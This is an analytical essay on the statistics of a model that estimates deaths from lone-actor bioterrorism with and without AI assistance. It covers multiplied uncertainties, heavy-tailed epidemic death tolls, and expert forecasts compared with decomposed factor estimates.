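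Officials have also made the opposite mistake. Before September 11, senior American officials were so preoccupied with states such as Iraq that they discounted al-Qaeda, according to CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at West Point. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's response to COVID-19, told Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) that he worried most about a different danger, an accidental release from a deliberate weapons programme. Righetti's model has no term for accidents, and counting graduates would do little to show how often they happen.

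In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, by contrast, Al Mauroni doubts that an angry loner would choose a virus over a gun, handle it safely and tell no one. He also doesn't see why states would need AI when they could use agents they already know. He asks how likely such attacks are, and how much the government should spend on such a remote risk compared with natural pandemics.

Righetti's model of lone attackers can account for Mauroni's objections. A preference for guns lowers the attempt rate, and mistakes or careless talk lower the chances of laboratory and operational success. His objections are therefore arguments about what values those factors should take, and he would have to show that Righetti's are too high. The two may disagree less about spending than the tone suggests. Righetti considers the baseline risk much smaller than other public health priorities, and even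 for his AI scenarios he recommends targeted safeguards that preserve the benefits of AI for science and medicine.

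## What multiplication does to uncertainty

Righetti estimates a baseline 0.15 percent chance of an epidemic each year, with a 90 percent credible interval whose upper end is about 70 times its lower end. To estimate deaths, he multiplies by one more uncertain factor, and the interval runs from 146 to 35,000 deaths a year, a 240-fold range. Each added uncertain factor widens the range, though by less than one might expect. When the range is wide, the median and mean are also far apart, and it is easy to mistake one for the other.

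### Why models use log-normal distributions

An analyst who puts the attempt rate at 0.3 per million, give or take a factor of ten, means that it probably lies between 0.03 and 3 per million. That range is symmetrical around 0.3 only on a logarithmic scale. A log-normal distribution describes this kind of belief, because it assumes that the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. The quantity itself never falls below zero, and its distribution has a long upper tail.

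The log-normal distribution suits multiplication. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the sum of independent normal variables is also normal, so the product of independent log-normal factors is log-normal. Even when the factors have other distributions, the product of many of them tends towards a log-normal, provided no single factor dominates.

The width of an interval can be measured in orders of magnitude, or powers of ten. From 0.03 to 3 is two orders. For independent log-normal factors, the squares of the widths add:

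width of product² = width₁² + width₂² + … + widthₙ²

The table applies this to biologists with doctorates, using Righetti's published intervals. The medians and means are those of log-normals with the same intervals.

| Factor | 90% interval | Width | Width² | Median | Mean | Righetti's single value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 40,000–400,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 126,000 | 162,000 | 150,000 |
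| Laboratory success | 5–50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 16% | 20% | 20% |
| Operational success | 40–100% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 63% | 66% | 65% |
| Attempts per million per year | 0.03–3 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Chance of an epidemic | 10–40% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 20% | 22% | 20% |
| Deaths per epidemic | 100,000–10 million | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1 million | 2.7 million | 2.5 million |
| Deaths per year | 18–32,000 | 3.2 | 10.5 | 760 | 10,000 | 2,900 |

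The squared widths add up to about 10.5, whose square root is 3.2, so the result spans a little over three orders of magnitude. This assumes the six factors are independent, in which case an overestimate of one often offsets an underestimate of another. Adding the widths without squaring them would give seven orders, which would be correct only if all six factors were always high together or low together.

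### Why the published interval is narrower

The published interval for total deaths spans only 2.4 orders of magnitude, possibly because of the distributions chosen. An appendix to Righetti's report lists log-normal distributions for the number of actors and for deaths, but beta distributions for the four probabilities. A beta distribution lies entirely between 0 and 1, which limits extreme high values more than a log-normal does.

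However, the appendix describes these beta distributions as approximating log-normals, and they seem to make little difference for specialists. Righetti gives the annual chance of an attack by this group as 0.02 to 6 percent, a 300-fold range, which is close to the 303-fold range predicted from the first four rows of the table.

Most of the narrowing seems to happen when the model adds up the three groups of attackers. The total is very low only if all three contributions are very low, so adding groups raises the bottom of the range much more than the top. If every factor is drawn separately for each group, log-normal distributions give a total of very roughly 170 to 50,000 deaths a year, or 2.5 orders of magnitude. Thinner upper tails in the beta distributions could account for the rest of the narrowing.

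Drawing the chance of an epidemic and its death toll separately for each group is questionable, since all three groups would rely on the same virus designs. Using one draw of each factor for all three groups would widen the uncertainty in the total to about 2.8 orders of magnitude.

### Mean and median

Half of the simulated results lie below the median. The mean is their average, and a few enormous values can pull it far above the median. For a log-normal distribution:

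mean ÷ median = exp(σ² / 2), where σ ≈ 0.7 × width in orders of magnitude

The mean is 1.3 times the median when the interval spans one order of magnitude, 2.7 times when it spans two, and about nine times when it spans three.

Righetti's estimate of how many Americans would attempt an attack because of extreme beliefs is a good check on the formula. His interval is 0.0056 to 1.7 attempts a year, for which the formula predicts a mean 4.5 times the median. He reports a mean of 0.46 and a median of 0.1, a ratio of 4.6. His "one attempt every ten years" comes from the median, whereas the mean implies about one every two years.

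The same distinction affects his headline result. According to the text beside one of his charts, the 2,000 baseline deaths a year are a median. Multiplying his single values gives nearly 4,000, which isn't the mean either, because 2.5 million deaths is close to the mean of its interval while 0.3 attempts per million is the median of its own, as the table shows. If total deaths follow a log-normal distribution with the published interval, the mean is about four times the median, or 8,000 a year.

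In the main AI scenario, the median is 14,000 deaths and the interval is 1,200 to 305,000. The same calculation gives a mean of about 58,000. Using means instead of medians raises the estimate of deaths added by AI from 12,000 to about 50,000 a year, and raises the annual harm, at Righetti's value per death, from $100 billion to more than $400 billion. The mean is the right statistic for this comparison because the mean of a difference equals the difference between the means, which isn't generally true of medians.

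The mean, however, depends heavily on the tail. Suppose the experts were overconfident, so that each 90 percent interval for the specialists had only a 70 percent chance of containing the true value. With log-normal distributions, the median would stay at 760 deaths a year, but the mean would rise from 10,000 to about 500,000. Much of that increase would come from impossible draws, such as success rates above 100 percent. Analysts should therefore report both the median and the mean, and say how much of the mean comes from the most extreme draws.

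Wide intervals also make the effect of AI look less certain than it is within the model. The annual chance of an epidemic is 0.02 to 1.4 percent in the baseline and 0.15 to 12.75 percent with AI. The overlap between these intervals doesn't mean that AI might make no difference, because both calculations contain the same unknown number of biologists and the same unknown quality of virus designs. If AI doubles one factor and leaves the others unchanged, the risk doubles whatever their values are.

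### When success at one stage predicts success at another

Multiplying the average success rate in the laboratory by the average success rate outside it understates the chance of succeeding at both stages if people who succeed at the first are also more likely to succeed at the second. A hypothetical population of science graduates illustrates the size of the error.

| | Share of graduates | Laboratory success | Operational success | Both |
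|---|---|---|---|---|
| More able | 10% | 9.1% | 53% | 4.8% |
| Others | 90% | 0.1% | 16% | 0.02% |
| Average | | 1% | 20% | 0.5% |

Multiplying the averages gives 0.2 percent, but the true figure is 0.5 percent, because half of the graduates who succeed in the laboratory also succeed operationally, compared with a fifth of all graduates.

Righetti's increase from about 20 to 50 percent for novices is an adjustment of this size. He made it after several reviewers of an earlier draft pointed out the problem, and he chose the new figure by judgment because a formal correlation parameter would have made the model harder to follow. One reviewer doubted the link, arguing that someone good at the science may be terrible at operational security. The 26 percent in Righetti's detailed tables implies a much weaker link, equivalent in the invented population to operational success rates of 27 percent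 for the more able and 19 percent for the others.

AI can also weaken the link between laboratory and operational success. Suppose it adds ten percentage points to everyone's chance of laboratory success and does nothing else. Most of the graduates who succeed in the laboratory would then come from the less able group, so the operational success rate among all who pass the laboratory stage would fall from 50 to 22 percent. The chance of passing both stages would rise fivefold, but an analyst who kept the 50 percent figure would predict an elevenfold rise. Righetti assumed that AI's help with planning would cancel this effect. In this example, that help would have to more than double the operational success rate.

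Experts can also understate a product by being too cautious at each stage. Righetti warned his reviewers about this "multiple-stage fallacy", in which people forget to assume that the earlier stages have succeeded, or avoid extreme probabilities even when they are warranted. If six stages each have a 95 percent chance of success, the whole chain has a 74 percent chance. An expert who cautiously puts each stage at 80 percent implies a 26 percent chance for the whole chain.

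### When estimates are wrong together

The errors in different estimates can also be correlated. If biologists turn out to be better at the laboratory work than expected, more of them may also think an attack worth trying. A correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of laboratory success and the attempt rate would widen the specialists' result from 3.2 to 3.5 orders of magnitude. The median would not change, but the mean would rise from 10,000 to about 16,000 deaths a year.

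Murray and colleagues describe two formal ways to represent dependence. If the cause is known, such as an attacker's skill, the analyst can make it a common parent of several stages in a Bayesian network. If the cause is unknown, the analyst can link the factors with a copula, a mathematical function that makes quantities tend to rise and fall together while preserving each one's distribution. Using a common parent makes the assumed mechanism explicit, so experts can dispute it. A copula needs only a measure of how strongly the factors are linked, but with no attack data that number is another guess. The team left copulas out of its models of computer attacks for simplicity, and acknowledges that it did not measure how the number of actors varies with the chance of success.

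It did preserve one source of correlation, by drawing all the factors in each simulation from a single expert. Suppose one expert gives each of three stages a 10 percent chance of success, and another gives each 50 percent. Multiplying the stages gives 0.1 percent for the first expert and 12.5 percent for the second, an average of 6.3 percent. Picking an expert at random for each stage would give an average of only 2.7 percent, because it would often combine one expert's high estimates with the other's low ones.

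### Impossible values and false precision

A log-normal distribution can produce probabilities above 100 percent. For specialists' operational success, the 95th percentile is 100 percent, so 5 percent of draws would exceed that limit. Capping those draws at 100 percent lowers the average by less than one percentage point. The problem grows if AI pushes other success rates towards 100 percent.

Beta distributions avoid this problem, but none can fit that interval exactly, because a beta always leaves some probability between its 95th percentile and 100 percent. Betas are slower to compute and less intuitive than log-normals, so Righetti used log-normals by default in his reviewers' survey. Murray and colleagues fit betas to probabilities and a related distribution called PERT, which has a fixed minimum and maximum, to other quantities. They concede that their method probably understates risks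 with heavy tails, and recommend modelling those tails separately.

The choice matters more for deaths. Righetti's instructions to reviewers include a hypothetical attack with a 50 percent chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40 percent chance of killing 100,000 and a 10 percent chance of killing 10 million. The average is about 1.05 million deaths, although the instructions give it as 1.4 million. A log-normal that covers only the likelier outcomes has an average of 0.4 million, and one that stretches to 10 million has an average of 2.7 million. Cutting the second one off at 10 million removes the top 5 percent of draws and lowers its average by more than a third, to 1.7 million.

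Running more simulations doesn't reduce this uncertainty. Righetti used 100,000 draws, so his lower limit of 146 deaths would change by only a percent or two if he reran the simulation. That stability reflects only how accurately the computer multiplied the assumptions, and the attempt rate alone could be wrong by a factor of ten. "Roughly a hundred to several tens of thousands of deaths" would describe the result better.

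### Reporting bounds instead

An analyst who doesn't trust any of these distributions can report bounds. The simplest method multiplies all the low values together, then all the high ones, and requires no assumption about the shape of the distributions or whether the factors are independent. For the specialists, this gives 0.24 to 2.4 million deaths a year.

True limits would be even wider than that range, because each factor has a 10 percent chance of lying outside its interval. If nothing is known about how the factors depend on each other, the chance that all six lie inside their intervals could be as low as 40 percent.

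A probability box, or p-box, is more informative. It replaces a single curve with an upper and a lower curve, and the true distribution can lie anywhere between them. Suppose an expert says only that laboratory success has a 5 percent chance of being below 5 percent and a 5 percent chance of being above 50 percent. The average could then be anywhere from 7 to 50 percent. The log-normal's average of 20 percent comes from its assumed shape, which the expert did not specify. Bounds can also allow for not knowing how success at one step depends on success at another. If 1 percent of graduates succeed in the laboratory and 20 percent succeed operationally, the share who manage both is between zero and 1 percent.

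Murray and colleagues note that methods of this kind represent interval-valued beliefs cleanly but can be demanding to compute. The methods also conflict with the view of the committee that reviewed the DHS bioterrorism assessment for the National Academies, which held that all uncertainty must eventually be encoded into probabilities for policy and decision making. An official with a limited budget has to decide how much weight to give the worst case, and a range from 0.24 to 2.4 million deaths does not help with that. Bounds are enough to decide only when every value within them leads to the same choice. Still, a probability that an expert gives under pressure can hide the fact that nobody knows the answer.

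Analysts can combine the two approaches by keeping distributions for the better-understood factors and reporting the result at both ends of the range for the least certain one. For the specialists, averaging over the other five factors gives about 375 expected deaths a year if the attempt rate is 0.03 per million, and about 37,500 if it is 3 per million. Officials with private information about attempts could choose the part of the range that fits what they know.

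## How many would die: the consequence factor and its tail

In Righetti's estimate for biologists, the number of deaths per epidemic is as uncertain as the attempt rate. No terrorist has ever caused an epidemic, so modellers use the death tolls of natural ones. From these they need only the relative frequency of small and large epidemics, because the other factors in the model already determine how often an attack starts one. But the average toll depends heavily on epidemics so large that there are few historical examples, if any.

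### Four centuries of epidemics

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) compiled a global list of epidemics since 1600. They fitted a distribution to the 395 that occurred by 1945, of which 182 had a known duration and death toll. They measured each epidemic's intensity as deaths per year divided by the world's population. The 1918 influenza pandemic had an intensity of 5.7 deaths per thousand people per year.

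The team left out epidemics that were still active and those that vaccines or effective treatments had ended, so the fit stops in 1945. The result therefore describes diseases that medicine could do little about.

The intensities closely follow a generalised Pareto distribution, which has one parameter for scale and another for how slowly large values become rare. At today's population, the fitted parameters imply a median of roughly 110,000 deaths a year among epidemics that kill at least 8,000 a year. For large epidemics, the distribution becomes a power law with an exponent of 0.71, so an epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times as rare.

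### When a Pareto tail has a mean

A distribution has a Pareto tail if the chance of exceeding a large value falls as a power of that value, like the number of actors in the risk chain model. For epidemics that kill at least m people:

chance that deaths reach x = (m / x)ᵃ

The mean is m plus the area under this curve from m upwards:

mean = m + m / (a − 1) = a × m / (a − 1), if a is greater than 1

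If the exponent of a power-law tail, a, is 1 or less, the mean number of deaths is infinite. With an exponent of 0.71, epidemics ten times as large are about a fifth as common, so they contribute roughly twice as many expected deaths, and the contribution doubles again with each further tenfold increase in size. With an exponent of 1.5, each tenfold increase contributes less than a third as many expected deaths as the one before, so the mean is finite.

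The true mean can't be infinite, since an epidemic can't kill more people than there are. The analyst has to cut the tail off somewhere. For a sharp cut-off at h deaths, Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, gives the formula:

mean = (a × m / (1 − a)) × ((h/m)¹⁻ᵃ − 1) / (1 − (m/h)ᵃ)

The table applies it to a simplified case in which every epidemic kills at least 10,000 people and the exponent is 0.71.

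| Largest possible toll | Median deaths | Mean deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 26,300 | 158,000 |
| 100 million | 26,500 | 330,000 |
| 1 billion | 26,500 | 666,000 |

Raising the cut-off from 10 million to 1 billion deaths increases the median by 1 percent and more than quadruples the mean. With the higher cut-off, only 0.7 percent of epidemics kill more than 10 million people, but they account for 76 percent of expected deaths. If the exponent were 1.5, the same change would increase the mean by 3 percent.

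### Where economists cut the tail

Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) had to choose a cut-off when they estimated the value of spare vaccine capacity in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*. Using a corrected version of the fit by Marani and colleagues, they calculated that an epidemic at least as intense as COVID-19 occurs about once in 105 years, compared with once in 59 years in the original paper. The tails of the two fits are almost identical.

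They set the limit at 17.8 deaths per thousand people a year, or about 140 million deaths a year today. It comes from the highest estimate they considered credible for the 1918 pandemic, 100 million deaths over three years. Halving the limit lowers the expected cost of deaths by about a third, and doubling it raises the cost by about a quarter. With no limit short of human extinction, the cost is 2.5 times as high.

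Glennerster and colleagues call their cut-off conservative. It is conservative in an argument for buying vaccine capacity, because the purchase is worthwhile even on a low estimate of the harm. In a model of AI risk, the same cut-off could understate the danger.

Fan, Jamison and Summers (2018) looked only at influenza in *Pandemic risk*. They combined historical pandemics since the 1700s with severe scenarios modelled for the insurance industry. Six of the historical pandemics each killed between 0.03 and 0.08 percent of the world's population, equivalent to 2 to 6 million people in 2017. The tail they fitted has an exponent of about 1.33, so its mean is finite, but most of the expected loss comes from rare, severe pandemics.

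They estimate that pandemic influenza alone kills an average of 720,000 people a year. Removing the adjustment for economic growth from Glennerster and colleagues' baseline and dividing by their value per life gives about 240,000 deaths a year from all epidemics. Glennerster and colleagues attribute part of the gap to their use of recent data on how often epidemics occur, which gives more weight to progress in medicine.

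### How Righetti arrived at 2.5 million

Righetti compared these sources to estimate deaths per epidemic. He took averages of 2.2 million deaths a year from Marani and colleagues and 1.5 million from Glennerster and colleagues, and assumed that an epidemic lasts two years. An earlier version of Fan and colleagues' influenza work implied about 20 million deaths per event. Influenza pandemics are global almost by definition, so this last average includes few of the smaller outbreaks in the other data.

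Without the influenza estimate, most of the averages lie between 1 and 4.5 million deaths. Also excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the range to between 0.4 and 1.1 million. Much of the averages therefore comes from events larger than almost anything in the record.

Righetti chose a range of 100,000 to 10 million deaths to get 2.5 million. He describes the low end as Ebola and the high end as slightly smaller than COVID-19. The Ebola label is wrong, since the West African outbreak of 2013–2016 killed about 11,300 people, roughly a ninth of his figure.

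A log-normal distribution with his range has a median of 1 million deaths, compared with about 230,000 for the historical curve fitted by Marani and colleagues if epidemics last two years. The log-normal distribution also has a thinner tail, with only about 3 percent of its mean coming from epidemics that kill more than 100 million. The higher median raises the mean and the thinner tail lowers it, so his estimate of 2.5 million can look like a simple average of the literature even though it gives the largest epidemics less weight than the historical curve does.

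Righetti has some support for both changes. Attackers who want mass deaths are less likely than nature to produce the mildest epidemics. The forecasters he surveyed, especially the biosecurity experts, thought human-caused epidemics killing more than 100 million people were far less likely than the historical data imply. He treats that survey as a check on his estimate, not as independent evidence.

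### How heavy is the tail?

The most alarming reading of the record is *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020), which covers 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median toll was 76,000 and the average 4.9 million. As Cirillo and Taleb added epidemics in chronological order, the largest one remained a substantial share of total deaths, though that share should shrink towards zero if the mean is finite.

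They estimated an exponent of about 0.62, which would give an ordinary Pareto tail an infinite mean. To get a finite mean, they transformed the data so that no epidemic's death toll could exceed the world's population. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, this gave a mean of 20.1 million deaths, compared with an average of 13.9 million in the historical record. They argue that a plain average of past epidemics understates the risk.

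Their evidence for an infinite-mean tail is weaker than they make it sound. The estimate comes from about 25 epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths each, and it is only about 1.2 standard errors from implying a finite mean. They also altered each death toll at random by up to 20 percent, and the estimate still implied an infinite mean. That test addresses errors in the recorded tolls, but not the small number of large epidemics.

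Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal tail, which has a finite mean, fitted them just as well. Data simulated from the log-normal looked like the real data on every measure that Cirillo and Taleb had used. As he restricted the analysis to larger epidemics, the estimated exponent rose and eventually passed 1, as it would if the tail were log-normal.

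Even a log-normal tail implies very large death tolls. For an epidemic that has killed a million people, Corral's fit predicts an average final toll of 109 million. The 18 such epidemics in the record averaged 21 million. Corral calls the higher figure exaggerated and says the results may depend more on the model than on the data.

Corral measured this dependence in a 2024 paper. He kept Cirillo and Taleb's exponent and tried different ways of ending the tail before it reached the whole of humanity. Depending on the method, the average death toll of epidemics above 200,000 deaths ranged from 2.7 million to 29.9 million, and the available data could not distinguish between the models. Cirillo and Taleb's transformation gave a higher mean than a sharp cut-off at the world's population because it concentrates probability near the death of everyone, a feature Corral considers unphysical.

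More historical work could improve the dataset. Only one epidemic in it began between 735 and 1485, and Corral found that it omits ten Spanish epidemics with more than 10,000 deaths each. But we would learn little about epidemics that kill a hundred million people by finding more of that size.

Taleb (2020) argued that risk management should focus on tails and extremes rather than averages. A decomposition model can partly do this with a loss-exceedance curve for deaths, like the ones insurers use for financial losses. The curve still depends on the assumed tail, but readers can see which parts of it rest on data. Officials who need an average should ask for it under more than one cut-off.

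### Are natural epidemics a fair proxy?

Even a perfect record of natural epidemics might misrepresent deliberate ones, because an attacker could look for a virus likely to cause severe harm. Design might also produce combinations of traits that have never occurred in nature. In that case, a tail estimated from historical epidemics could be too thin, meaning that it would understate the probability of extremely high death tolls.

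Death tolls could also be lower for several reasons. An attacker with limited skill may choose the virus that is easiest to make rather than the one that would kill the most people. People may already be immune to a known virus, and Righetti notes that strains from past pandemics would not necessarily cause another pandemic today. As Walsh pointed out, greater harm may require a more difficult attack, so the worst outcomes may be out of reach for most attackers.

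Modern medicine also makes old epidemics a doubtful guide. The largest event in Cirillo and Taleb's data is the Black Death, which killed almost 140 million people. Plague caused it, and antibiotics have sharply reduced plague outbreaks. But the tail remains even without the Black Death. Corral found nearly the same exponent in epidemics from 1485 to 2000 as in the full dataset.

Public health measures can also limit an epidemic once it has started. Marani and colleagues cite modelling which suggests that, without restrictions, COVID-19 might have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries. But such measures don't rule out a very large death toll. COVID-19 killed about 21 million people, by the estimate that Glennerster and colleagues use, even though vaccines arrived at record speed.

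It is also unclear how to convert old death tolls into modern ones. The Antonine plague of the second century killed about 7.5 million people, or 3.7 percent of humanity. Cirillo and Taleb calculate that the same share of today's population would be 283 million people. Corral questions whether deaths should rise in proportion to the world's population, since an epidemic may affect only one region.

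Deaths from human violence are another proxy. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) extrapolates power laws from terrorism and warfare to biological attacks that could threaten humanity's survival. This approach accounts for intent, but most of the attacks in the data used weapons that can't spread from person to person. Natural epidemics are a better proxy for contagion, though they are most useful for the middle of the distribution, where there are many cases, and least useful for the extreme death tolls that dominate the mean.

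### AI that makes attacks deadlier or more frequent

If AI only makes successful attacks more frequent, expected deaths rise by the same ratio, but the number of added deaths depends on the tail. In the simplified example, going from one epidemic a century to two adds about 1,600 expected deaths a year if no epidemic can kill more than 10 million people, and about 6,700 if the limit is 1 billion.

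For AI that increases severity, even the ratio depends on which epidemics become deadlier. The table uses the 1 billion cut-off.

| Effect of AI on severity | Median deaths per epidemic | Mean deaths per epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26,500 | 666,000 |
| Doubles the toll of every epidemic below 10 million deaths | 53,100 | 823,000 |
| Doubles the chance that an epidemic exceeds 10 million deaths | 26,800 | 1.17 million |

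Doubling the death toll of all but the very large epidemics, which is more than 99 percent of them, raises the mean death toll by 24 percent. Doubling the chance of a very large epidemic, from 0.7 to 1.4 percent, raises the mean by 76 percent but barely changes the typical epidemic. An evaluation of whether AI would make a typical attack deadlier could therefore miss most of the added risk.

AI might also let attackers cause epidemics that nobody could have caused before. If it raised the maximum death toll from 10 million to 1 billion, expected deaths would increase as much as if attacks became 4.2 times as frequent. We can't tell from past epidemics whether AI could do this, because the maximum depends on what an attacker could make rather than on what nature has produced.

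A cut-off can easily enter a model unnoticed, as in Righetti's scenario with a deadlier virus. The scenario uses an average of 10 million deaths and a 90 percent interval of 100,000 to 100 million, but a log-normal with that interval has a mean of about 29 million. The mean falls to about 10 million only if no epidemic can kill more than 100 million people.

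## Direct forecasts compared with multiplied factors

Anyone who distrusts a product of six guesses can ask experts for the final number directly. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, did this in the 2025 survey that Righetti used for some of his factors. Righetti also asked eleven reviewers to put their own numbers into his model and say how much they believed the result.

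### The 2025 survey

Williams and colleagues asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. Respondents then estimated this chance again for each of 13 hypothetical AI capabilities, assuming that tests in early 2026 had found the capability.

| Assumption | Median expert forecast |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
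| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Superforecasters gave similar answers about AI capabilities. The safeguards combine protections against misuse of proprietary AI models with mandatory screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA. The experts expected them to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, but their forecasts don't show whether this was because fewer people would try or because more of them would fail.

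A forecaster's baseline has to equal the average of their forecasts with and without a capability, weighted by the chance that the capability arrives in time. Someone who puts the annual risk at 1.5 percent with the capability and 0.3 percent overall can give it at most a 20 percent chance of arriving, because 20 percent of 1.5 percent already makes up the full 0.3 percent. That fits the survey, in which most respondents expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken at face value, the forecasts then imply an annual risk of about 1.5 percent, five times the baseline.

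Forecasters don't seem to have raised their estimates that far. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a follow-up survey of 77 forecasters after o3's result. The question was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion, but the median forecast was again 0.3 percent. The two panels had different mixes of specialists, and some of the 77 may not have known about o3 or may have thought the virology test a poor guide to danger. People may also react much more strongly to a hypothetical capability than to one that has arrived.

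Forecasters also disagree widely, which the medians don't show. In the follow-up, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005 percent or less and a quarter put it at 1 percent or more, a 200-fold gap. Righetti reports that when forecasters judged whether a virus design capable of causing an epidemic already exists, their answers fell into two clusters, and a median between two clusters may be an estimate that hardly anyone agrees with.

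### When someone measures a factor

Nobody can yet score a forecast of the total risk, but the follow-up included a forecast of one factor that can be scored. Its respondents predicted the results of a laboratory trial in which novices attempted three tasks relevant to making a virus. The median forecast was that 27 percent of the novices with AI would complete all three, but only 5 percent did. The superforecasters' median of 16 percent was closer than the virologists' 40 percent, although the groups were small enough that the difference could be due to chance.

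After seeing the results, 65 of the forecasters answered the risk question again. Their median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, and 30 of them didn't change their answer. The 15 forecasters who had predicted the trial best had started with a lower median, 0.18 percent. Respondents also moved closer together in their forecasts, but they had seen each other's predictions as well as the trial results, so the convergence is weak evidence of greater accuracy.

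A large error in one factor need not change the total much. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters about a future trial in which 25 percent of novices with AI succeed, compared with 5 percent of those without it. The median risk forecast for that case was 0.7 percent, so a fivefold increase in the success rate roughly doubled the forecast risk. In Righetti's model, multiplying the laboratory success of both non-specialist groups by five, with no other changes, also doubles the annual chance of an epidemic, because biologists account for most of the baseline risk. The match may be partly luck, since the survey also covers accidents and other kinds of attacker. Still, the forecasters seem to have allowed for the other barriers without being given a list of them.

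### Eleven reviewers of the six-factor model

In March and April 2025, six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters worked through Righetti's model. He chose the experts from people he could reach, looking for a range of views, and suggested that each reviewer spend about five hours. The reviewers read a draft with his reasoning, then gave a 5th and a 95th percentile for each factor, for each group of attackers, in each scenario. An online calculator multiplied their figures. After seeing the product, they gave a final estimate, which could differ from it. They could also revise their answers after reading a summary of everyone's results.

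The table compares Righetti's estimates with the experts' median final estimates.

| Scenario | Estimate | Capable actors | Annual chance of an epidemic | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Righetti | 89,000 | 0.15% | 2,000 |
| | Six experts | 75,000 | 0.2% | 5,000 |
| AI helps graduates make and use a virus | Righetti | 981,000 | 1.05% | 14,000 |
| | Six experts | 350,000 | 0.6% | 7,000 |
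| AI also helps find a more dangerous virus | Righetti | 981,000 | 1.3% | 52,000 |
| | Six experts | 350,000 | 0.8% | 68,000 |

Across all eleven reviewers, the median chance of an epidemic rises from 0.1 to 0.6 percent in the first AI scenario, and deaths rise from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. The reviewers expected AI to add 6,000 deaths a year, about half of Righetti's estimate.

The experts' medians can't be treated as a single model. Dividing median deaths by the median chance of an epidemic gives 2.5 million deaths per epidemic in the baseline and about 1.2 million in the first AI scenario, even though nothing in that scenario makes epidemics milder. Each median may come from a different expert, so the medians together need not match anyone's beliefs. Subtracting the baseline deaths from those in the first AI scenario gives an AI contribution of only 2,000 deaths a year, even though the median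 chance of an epidemic triples. A better summary would calculate AI's contribution for each expert and then take the median.

Several reviewers gave final estimates somewhat different from the products of their own factors, but Righetti judged the model a good approximation overall. This is limited support for multiplying, because the reviewers saw the product just before giving their final answers, and anyone without a strong opinion could easily have adopted it. Righetti had also asked them for quick estimates of the number of capable actors and the chance of an attack before they worked through the factors. Comparing those early estimates with the products would be a better test.

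The six expert reviewers' typical baseline interval widened at each stage of the calculation. It spanned about one order of magnitude for the number of capable actors (20,000 to 238,000), two for the chance of an epidemic (0.01 to 1 percent) and three for deaths (58 to 237,000 a year). Each end of these intervals is the median of the reviewers' own limits, so the intervals leave out much of the disagreement between reviewers. For some factors, two reviewers' intervals didn't overlap.

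The reviewers' agreement with Righetti isn't independent evidence, because they had read his estimates first. He acknowledges that giving them more information anchored them to it. Respondents to the 2025 survey hadn't seen his figures, and he says he didn't know the survey's median when he arrived at 0.15 percent. But the survey covered the risk of all human-caused epidemics, including those from laboratory accidents and state programmes. If both numbers are right, lone attackers account for about half of that risk, which many of the analysts who worry most about accidents or organised groups would reject.

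### What splitting reveals and what it leaves out

Four reviewers thought that people with technical training were less likely to turn to violence and two thought the opposite, a disagreement that direct forecasts would not have shown. Righetti's baseline depends heavily on this point, because he assumes that biologists are ten times as likely as science graduates to attempt an attack. If the two groups were equally likely to attempt one, the baseline would fall from 0.16 to 0.05 percent, but the first AI scenario would fall only from 1.14 to 0.92 percent. AI would then multiply the risk by 17 instead of seven. Two experts could give the same direct forecast of today's risk and still disagree this much about the effect of AI, and their forecasts would not show why.

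A separate dispute is whether multiplying factors is also more accurate than forecasting the risk directly. SaferAI's models of computer attacks use expert panels to turn AI test scores into probabilities. In an online discussion of these models, a critic asked whether the results were any better than describing an AI system to experts and asking them for the annual risk. Krys, who works on the models, replied that in his team's experience narrower questions were easier to answer, but he was unsure whether the benefit remained once the team combined the answers.

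The critic doubted that agreement on narrow questions was a strength. If experts agree about every factor but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the factors combine, and a model built by the organisers hides that disagreement. The critic also thought that a fixed product could omit large effects, such as more attackers emerging after a successful attack or defenders spending more after heavy losses. An expert who forecasts the total directly can take such reactions into account.

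Krys accepted that the models handled these reactions poorly, but doubted that experts could track them all in their heads. He also worried that experts answering a broad question may each picture a different attack, so nobody can tell whether they disagree about the facts or are interpreting the question differently. A single number also doesn't help funders choose which safeguards to fund. He wanted to eventually collect both kinds of estimate and use the direct ones to find where the factors were unrealistic.

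Righetti's exercise did some of this by letting reviewers give a forecast that differed from the product of the factors. A difference is most informative when the reviewer explains it, because the reason may point to something the model lacks. One reviewer complained that the model left out how a virus interacts with its environment and with social conditions. Another couldn't separate operational success from laboratory success because the two were "too intertwined", an objection that changing the numbers would not have resolved.

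Much of this dispute is about which estimate to believe. The critic supported asking experts to explain their forecasts, optionally with explicit models, because explanations make forecasts easier to audit. But it is hard to decide on a specific safeguard without considering the factors separately.

### What experiments have found

The experimental evidence comes from much easier questions. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) randomly assigned 280 people to estimate quantities either directly or by multiplying estimates of their parts. Six of the ten quantities were in the millions or billions, such as the number of car accidents in the United States each year, and the other four were small, such as the number of American presidents.

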